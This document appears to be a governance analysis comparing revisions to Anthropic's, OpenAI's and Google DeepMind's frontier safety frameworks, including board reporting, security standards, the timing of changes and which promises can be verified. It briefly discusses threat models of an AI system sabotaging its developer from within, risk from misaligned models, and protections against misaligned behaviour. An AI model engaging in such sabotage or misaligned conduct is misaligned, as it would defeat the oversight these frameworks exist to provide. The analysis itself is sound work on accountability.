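| Regular report to the board | Monthly, though the SAG's chair, leadership or the board could change the interval | None | Removed |
| Papers on individual cases | Sent to the board automatically | Available to the SSC on request | Weakened |
| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership | Weakened |
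| Power to reverse decisions | The board | The board | Unchanged |
| Urgent review | The SAG handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership | The same, with no deadline | Unchanged |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | None | Removed |

One argument for the revision is that a specialised committee would review reports better than a whole board. A monthly report can also become a routine that nobody studies, and the old rule let leadership make it less frequent. The SSC has used its power to ask questions, and its chair testified that some of its requests delayed launches. Since October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general have also given the committee powers that the framework does not mention.

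These are good reasons to send the reports to the committee instead of the full board, but weaker reasons to stop sending them, because a committee can ask only about problems it suspects. At least one monthly report would have been due between 26 May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, and 11 July, when the break-in began. It might not have helped, because the staff who saw the early signs did not recognise their importance, but someone would have had to consider what the directors needed to know.

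OpenAI was more open about ending its drills, writing that it was turning to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a safeguard holds, but not whether staff know who may stop a test at night. On 19 July 2026, responders began to stop the tests more than five hours after the first alert. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. A good drill could have exposed the need for them earlier.

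OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 added a process for safety incidents and a duty to present material changes in the framework to the SSC and the Irish board, but it did not restore the monthly report.

#### Changes to what the company must escalate

A company can also change a duty by changing what triggers it. In 2023, OpenAI tracked a model's ability to persuade people, with levels up to Critical. It dropped this category in April 2025, so the SAG no longer had a persuasion threshold to apply. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned the risk to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The company argued that many problems with persuasion needed a response from society and did not fit its definition of severe harm.

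In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi was not convinced by this argument. Thezvi agrees that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but says this does not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. The old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Thezvi argues that such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, so OpenAI's argument fits the lower levels better than Critical. The subject returned in the governance framework as "harmful manipulation".

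OpenAI's rule for releases also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate protections, after previously refusing to release any model above "medium risk". The change is smaller than it sounds because the earlier limit, from 2023, applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities could already qualify for release if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

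OpenAI used to test its safeguards by running the same ability tests on the protected model, a method it has since called flawed. A model that refuses every dangerous question will appear safe on such a test, even if an attacker can easily get past the refusals. Examining each safeguard separately is better. But the old rule set a named limit on the remaining risk, while the new one requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

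Other changes made the framework stricter. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit flaws of all severity levels "across all software projects". The 2025 wording sets a lower threshold, requiring success against "many" hardened critical systems. The current rule for halting development at the Critical level also omits the 2023 exception for development that improved safety.

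OpenAI's testing schedule became less exact. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. A 16-fold increase would have required about four rounds of tests (2⁴ = 16), compared with two under Anthropic's fourfold rule (4² = 16). OpenAI now tests before each covered launch, and at a suitable point in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI said it was using more automated tests because it releases models more often, but that does not explain why it dropped the fixed trigger during training.

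### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has added procedures to its framework since the first version in May 2024. The February 2025 version named three internal councils and introduced the conditional promise to governments, which remained in version 3.0. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which extend reviews to less severe dangers.

Version 3.1's approval requirement for high-risk internal work is the company's strictest procedural rule. The promise to governments and the periodic reviews of stealthy models are looser. Because the named councils are all internal, the additions have increased the company's own checks but have not given an outside overseer more power.

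### Who can change the rules

| Question | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | The chief executive and the RSO | Not specified; the SAG reviews proposals | The SAG, several senior officers or executive leadership |
| Who approves it? | The board | Leadership, though the board may reverse the decision | No named approver; the legal team oversees the process |
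| Who else takes part? | The LTBT gives its views | The SAG makes a recommendation | The SSC and the Irish board see material updates |
| When must the public learn of it? | By the day it takes effect | No deadline | Within 30 days of the update |
| How often must the company review the text? | No fixed interval | At least yearly | At least every 12 months |

Anthropic has the strongest check on its executives, because they cannot change the policy without the board's approval. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can object to a change but cannot block it, even if it reduces the trust's own powers. However, the trust elects some of the directors, so the board has reason to take its objections seriously.

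Anthropic's duty to notify the public of changes has become slightly weaker. It used to promise to publish a new version "before any changes take effect", but now may publish it on the day they take effect. The difference could be only a few hours, since the old rule set no minimum notice period. Neither version guarantees outsiders a chance to comment.

OpenAI's 2023 procedure required a team that wanted to change the framework to submit the new wording with the evidence for the change "and evidence against". Leadership and the board both received the case. Under the current 2025 version, the SAG still reviews proposals, but nobody has to set out the opposing evidence or send it to the board.

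OpenAI sometimes announces a revision long before publishing it. On 7 February 2025, it wrote that it was refining its thresholds and safeguards, and the new version appeared 67 days later. In August 2026, it again promised changes without publishing the new text. Outsiders then know that a revision is coming, but not which duties they should defend.

### The security change of May 2025

Critics of voluntary frameworks worry that a company can relax a duty just before having to meet it. The best test of this worry is Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that might help novices make biological weapons. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, when all of Anthropic's models were still under the lower ASL-2 standard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections later that month.

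The standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including the company's own employees. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

Version 2.2 defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard no longer had to stop these employees, who were the best placed to steal a model, but Anthropic still promised strong controls against employees without such access.

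#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not require protection against employees who could steal the model. For biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that there were relatively few such employees and that they did not significantly affect the risk.

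For automated research, the main danger Anthropic had identified was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it. This part of the argument is fairly strong for the threshold that then required ASL-3 security, a model able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, although a stolen copy could still help a careless competitor.

The argument about biology is weaker. A single employee could publish the weights, after which anyone with enough computing power could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, and version 2.2 required it to do so quickly, but nobody can recall weights from the internet. Theft could therefore be a greater danger than a jailbreak, even if it is much less likely.

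A small number of employees can also add up to a significant risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people can reach the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% a year.

If the chance per person is 1 in 100,000, the total falls to about 0.5%. Anthropic's conclusion might hold only with the lower figure, and the company published no estimate.

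#### What the timing shows

Staff often discover a requirement is impractical only when they prepare to meet it, so a late revision can be honest. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons. Its policy required a revision at about this time, because the company had to add thresholds for more dangerous abilities as it moved a model to stronger safeguards. But that requirement was meant to prepare for the next level of danger, not to narrow the protections for the current one.

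It is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording in May 2025. If it could, it had no need to change the standard before the launch. If it could not, the old policy would have required interim measures with equal assurance or, failing that, stronger restrictions, and the revision removed that requirement. Anthropic's published reasons concern what protection the model needed and do not settle the question.

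The approval process offered limited protection against such a conflict of interest. The chief executive and the RSO propose policy changes, and under version 2.2 they also judged whether the safeguards met the standard. The board had to approve the revision, but directors who want a launch to succeed may share the executives' interest in an easier rule. The trustees, who have no financial stake, could only give their views.

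Other revisions also came shortly before a company had to apply the affected rule.

| Revision | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections | At most 61 days |
| 15 April 2025: OpenAI changes its release rule for High models | ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High | About three months |
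| 8 July 2026: Anthropic revises its threshold for automated research | The coverage date of its August Risk Report | 7 days |

Timing alone does not show that any of these companies acted in bad faith. Anthropic said its safety levels no longer matched how dangerous abilities emerge, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's revision added detailed reports on safeguards. The July 2026 revision ruled out one way of meeting the research threshold, but Anthropic still declared it met four months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on policy changes since the previous report, so readers could see that the definition had changed.

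The security change is the most troubling case because it only reduced the company's duties and came so close to the launch. It shows that a developer can follow its amendment procedure and still relax a duty just before the duty applies.

It would help if companies let stricter rules take effect at once but delayed looser ones for 60 days after publication. The May 2025 change would then have taken effect on 13 July, and Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier standard at its launch. The main drawback is that a company might have to keep a requirement for two months after finding it pointless or even harmful. Anthropic could avoid this by allowing an immediate change with the LTBT's approval, since the trustees would not profit from an earlier launch.

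### The direction of change

| Developer | Duty | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tell the board and LTBT about safety decisions | From before acting to after approving a Risk Report | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Obtain approval when marginal risk plays a major role | The LTBT must now consent as well as the board | Strengthened |
| Anthropic | Have the board approve tests in advance | Dropped in October 2024 | Removed |
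| Anthropic | Run full tests at fixed intervals | From three months to six, then no fixed interval | Weakened, then removed |
| Anthropic | Publish regular risk assessments | Full Risk Reports every three to six months | Added |
| Anthropic | Brief the LTBT and arrange reviews it requests | Required since April 2026 | Added |
| Anthropic | Share full reports with staff | Wider than in 2025, but narrowed in July 2026 | Strengthened, then weakened |
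| Anthropic | Tell the board about reported breaches | Quarterly updates now cover every report | Strengthened |
| Anthropic | Prepare for incidents | Now at least partly in the compliance framework | Moved |
| Anthropic | Notify the US government | Dropped in February 2026 | Removed |
| OpenAI | Send the board a monthly report | Dropped in April 2025 | Removed |
| OpenAI | Send directors papers on each case | Now available on request | Weakened |
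| OpenAI | Respect the board's power to reverse decisions | Same wording | Unchanged |
| OpenAI | Review urgent risks quickly | Still no deadline | Unchanged |
| OpenAI | Hold yearly drills | Dropped in April 2025 | Removed |
| OpenAI | Assess persuasion risks | Now in other policies and the governance framework | Moved |
| OpenAI | Show overseers material changes to the governance framework | Required since May 2026 | Added |
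| Google DeepMind | Submit safety questions to named councils | Introduced in February 2025 | Added |
| Google DeepMind | Tell governments about unmitigated risks | Introduced in February 2025, with many conditions | Added |
| Google DeepMind | Review less severe dangers | Introduced in April 2026 | Added |

Anthropic's overseers and the public now receive more information each year, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are less certain to hear about a particular model before its release. The current rules are probably better than the 2025 rules for a danger that builds up slowly, but worse for a single risky launch.

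OpenAI's framework now does less to keep the board informed. The restructuring agreements let the SSC halt a release, which may partly make up for this, but the committee can do so only if it learns of a problem in time. Google DeepMind has strengthened its procedures, though from a low starting point, and its framework still subjects executives to less independent oversight than Anthropic's does.

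## Whether the promises were kept

Anyone can check whether a company published a report on time. Outsiders learn about a notice to a board or trust only if someone involved makes it public, and notices to governments are usually confidential. The record is therefore most complete for public reports, and the lack of a public record of a private notice does not show that a company broke its promise to give one.

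Each promise examined here receives one of five verdicts: kept, kept late, disputed, cannot be verified, or withdrawn before it was tested. "Cannot be verified" means that public evidence does not show whether the promise was kept.

### Public reports

Anthropic met both of its policy's time limits for its second Risk Report. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. Counting from 24 February, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect, the gap was 171 days, ten days short of the six-month limit. The August report's coverage date, 15 July, was 30 days before publication, the most the policy allows.

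Anthropic also intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", but it is harder to judge whether they are. Axios reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of such reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to disclose, though his praise assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

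Two other publications appeared as promised. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed on 7 April, between the two Risk Reports.

The 30-day rule for riskier internal models is much harder to check. According to Mowshowitz, an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met the deadline for Model 2, because they don't know whether or when it concluded that the model posed significantly greater risks. The analysis in the August report was on time if Anthropic reached that conclusion on 15 July or later, but late if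 it did so earlier and had published no separate analysis.

Anthropic's goals for its own safety work are easier to track, because *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists past goals with their original wording, their target dates and the company's level of confidence at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, based on its own assessment.

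### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortcomings:

- it completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- it changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update;
- some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step;
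- in one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy described.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and said the three extra days had led to better tests. This is plausible, but outsiders know about the lapses only because the company reported them. Anthropic also responded to the first lapse by doubling the interval, so the same delay would no longer count as late.

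The more serious lapse was that contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological weapons filters for eleven months. Anthropic had introduced those filters in May 2025, so the gap must still have been open when it published its first Risk Report. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, as The Next Web reported, and so kept its promise to report noteworthy departures from its safeguards.

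The missing filters themselves come closest, of anything in the record, to a clearly broken promise. Anthropic might answer that, for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, its policy at the time allowed access controls and monitoring instead of the usual safeguards. Whether contractors qualified would depend on how carefully the company had vetted and monitored them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

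OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. The group argued that this also violated SB 53, which makes such commitments binding. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

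OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

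The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. But OpenAI explained the rule in the same document that applied it to a new product, which invites the suspicion that it chose the convenient reading. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in hacking without firm evidence, yet it relied on substitute tests to conclude that the model lacked autonomy, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

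The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling appears to have followed. The verdict is therefore "disputed". Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate framework for complying with California law, so a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework might now carry less legal weight.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin was also one of the experts who told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI appeared to have a model at the Critical level. If they were right, OpenAI's duty to halt development began well before its first Critical finding, which concerned Astra.

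### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. It published the first model card, a summary of the model's design and tests, about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card was late and contained too little about tests for severe risks.

Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It had earlier defended the missing model card by saying the release was experimental.

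The Seoul commitments called for public transparency but set no deadline for documents about a particular model, so Google could argue that it had not missed a deadline. The critics had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because a safety document is most useful before people start using a model, and people could already use this one. SB 53 now requires a public report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model, which would make a similar delay much harder to defend.

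### Notices to boards and trusts

Anthropic's policy page, as updated in May 2026, had no record of when the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) received the February Risk Report. Anthropic probably sent it, because directors and trustees could see from the public version that a report existed and would have noticed if their own copy had not arrived. But this is only weak evidence of whether they received it within two days or six weeks.

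Outsiders would find it harder to notice a missing quarterly update on suspected breaches, because the public does not know how many reports employees make. They would also have difficulty checking whether OpenAI kept its old promise of a monthly report to its board, because the company has not published a list of the reports it sent.

The recipients could answer some of these questions themselves. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the LTBT chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors but is opaque. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. That gives the trustees a regular opportunity to say whether and when they received each report and briefing.

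The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures could also check the dates of private notices without revealing their contents. The May 2026 policy page included no results from this review, and the policy does not require the company to publish any.

Anthropic promised to ask its staff for criticism, and this private step has some outside confirmation. For its review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) received a confidential supplement that included an internal review of the report. This is good evidence that Anthropic asked for criticism, but it does not show whether the executives read the criticism before approving the report.

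### Notices to governments

Anthropic's promise to notify the US government applied in May 2025, when the company first used its third level of protections for Claude Opus 4. The policy page does not mention a notice to an agency that month. Anthropic lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that have tested its models, so some officials probably knew a good deal about the models' abilities. The company also announced the stronger protections publicly.

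Neither fact shows that Anthropic gave an agency the information it had promised. If Anthropic sent no notice, an agency would have had little way to notice, because the policy never named which agency should receive it. Outsiders also do not know whether Google DeepMind ever found an unmitigated risk that would have called for a notice under its own promise.

### Promises withdrawn before a test

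According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never had to keep its promise to pause before dropping it in February 2026.

Anthropic also dropped a less prominent duty at the same time. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced the rule two weeks later. Anthropic had voluntarily written a similar report for that model, which weakens the criticism, but readers never learned how the company would have acted if the duty had applied.

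Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still disagree about what such changes reveal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Calvin listed the abandoned pause among complaints about the company. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strong biological filters and the delay of its Mythos model.

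Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They are weaker evidence that it would have kept a promise to stop, because it made each decision at the time and could weigh the loss first. Mowshowitz draws a similar distinction in the commentary on the August report. He expects leading developers to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it has not crossed a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. Such a company might behave well on the whole, but outsiders could not predict its behaviour from its rules.

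### What the outside scorecards measure

Two nonprofits published grades for AI companies in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of independent experts to judge companies on several subjects, including governance and accountability. The panel used public documents and a survey of the companies. SaferAI scored how well each company's published practices covered the main steps of risk management, including governance.

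| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall grade | SaferAI, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |

These grades are useful for comparing what companies had put in place by mid-2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. They are much less useful for judging whether companies followed their own rules, since a company could earn a high score for requiring a notice to its board and then fail to send it. METR's reviews are more thorough because METR sees confidential evidence, but they mostly assess whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are sound, not whether the company met its procedural deadlines.

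### The verdicts

| Promise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Kept |
| Anthropic: describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication | Kept |
| Anthropic: write a sabotage report for models beyond Opus 4.5 | Kept for Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic: improve its search for ways around its filters by January 2027 | Kept, by its own assessment |
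| Anthropic: complete tests every three months, under its first policy | Kept late, by three days |
| OpenAI: protect against misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed |
| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level | Disputed |
| Google: be transparent about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disputed |
| Anthropic: analyse riskier internal models within 30 days | Cannot be verified |
| Anthropic: send approved Risk Reports promptly to the board and LTBT | Cannot be verified |
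| Anthropic: update the board every quarter on suspected breaches | Cannot be verified |
| Anthropic: commission a yearly review of its procedures | Cannot be verified |
| Anthropic: notify the US government about models needing stronger protections | Cannot be verified |
| OpenAI: send its board a monthly report, until April 2025 | Cannot be verified |
| Google DeepMind: aim to tell governments about unmitigated risks | Cannot be verified |
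| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards are not ready | Withdrawn before it was tested |
| Anthropic: explain how it has reduced misalignment risks after a model crosses the entry-level research threshold | Withdrawn before it was tested |

Seven of the 17 promises cannot be verified, and all seven depend on a private decision, a private recipient or both. The frameworks rarely require a company to prove that it sent a notice, and directors and officials usually have their own duties of confidentiality. Members of Congress can also struggle to get answers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office, they repeated a question about whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before the company found its incidents in July 2026, and wrote that the company's first reply had not addressed the question.

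This imbalance can make the more open company look worse. Critics can tell when a public report is late but not when a private one is, so a developer that makes many checkable promises will draw more complaints than one that promises little or reports only in private.

### A minimal public record

A company could make most of these promises checkable by publishing a few dates.

| Duty | What the company would publish | What could stay private |
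|---|---|---|
| Notice to a board or trust | The dates of the decision and of the notice | The report and any discussion of it |
| Notice to a government | The agency and the date | The model's dangerous abilities |
| Analysis of a riskier internal model | The dates of first use and of the company's determination | The model's name and design |
| Updates on suspected breaches | The date of each update and the number of reports | Who made the reports, and the details |
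| Yearly review | The reviewer, the date and any missed duties | The underlying evidence |

With such a record, an outsider could tell in minutes whether a notice was on time. If no event required a notice during the year, the company could state that too, which would help outsiders check a promise like Google DeepMind's. A developer worried about alerting competitors or attackers could publish the entry some months later.

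The company would still write the record, but SB 53 bans materially misleading statements, so a false entry would be risky. Recipients could also confirm the dates. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If their access covers board papers, they could check the published dates against them.

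Published deadlines can also encourage haste, and the extra three days apparently improved Anthropic's late tests in 2024. The record should have room for a reason beside each missed date, so readers can tell a short delay for better evidence from a notice someone forgot to send.
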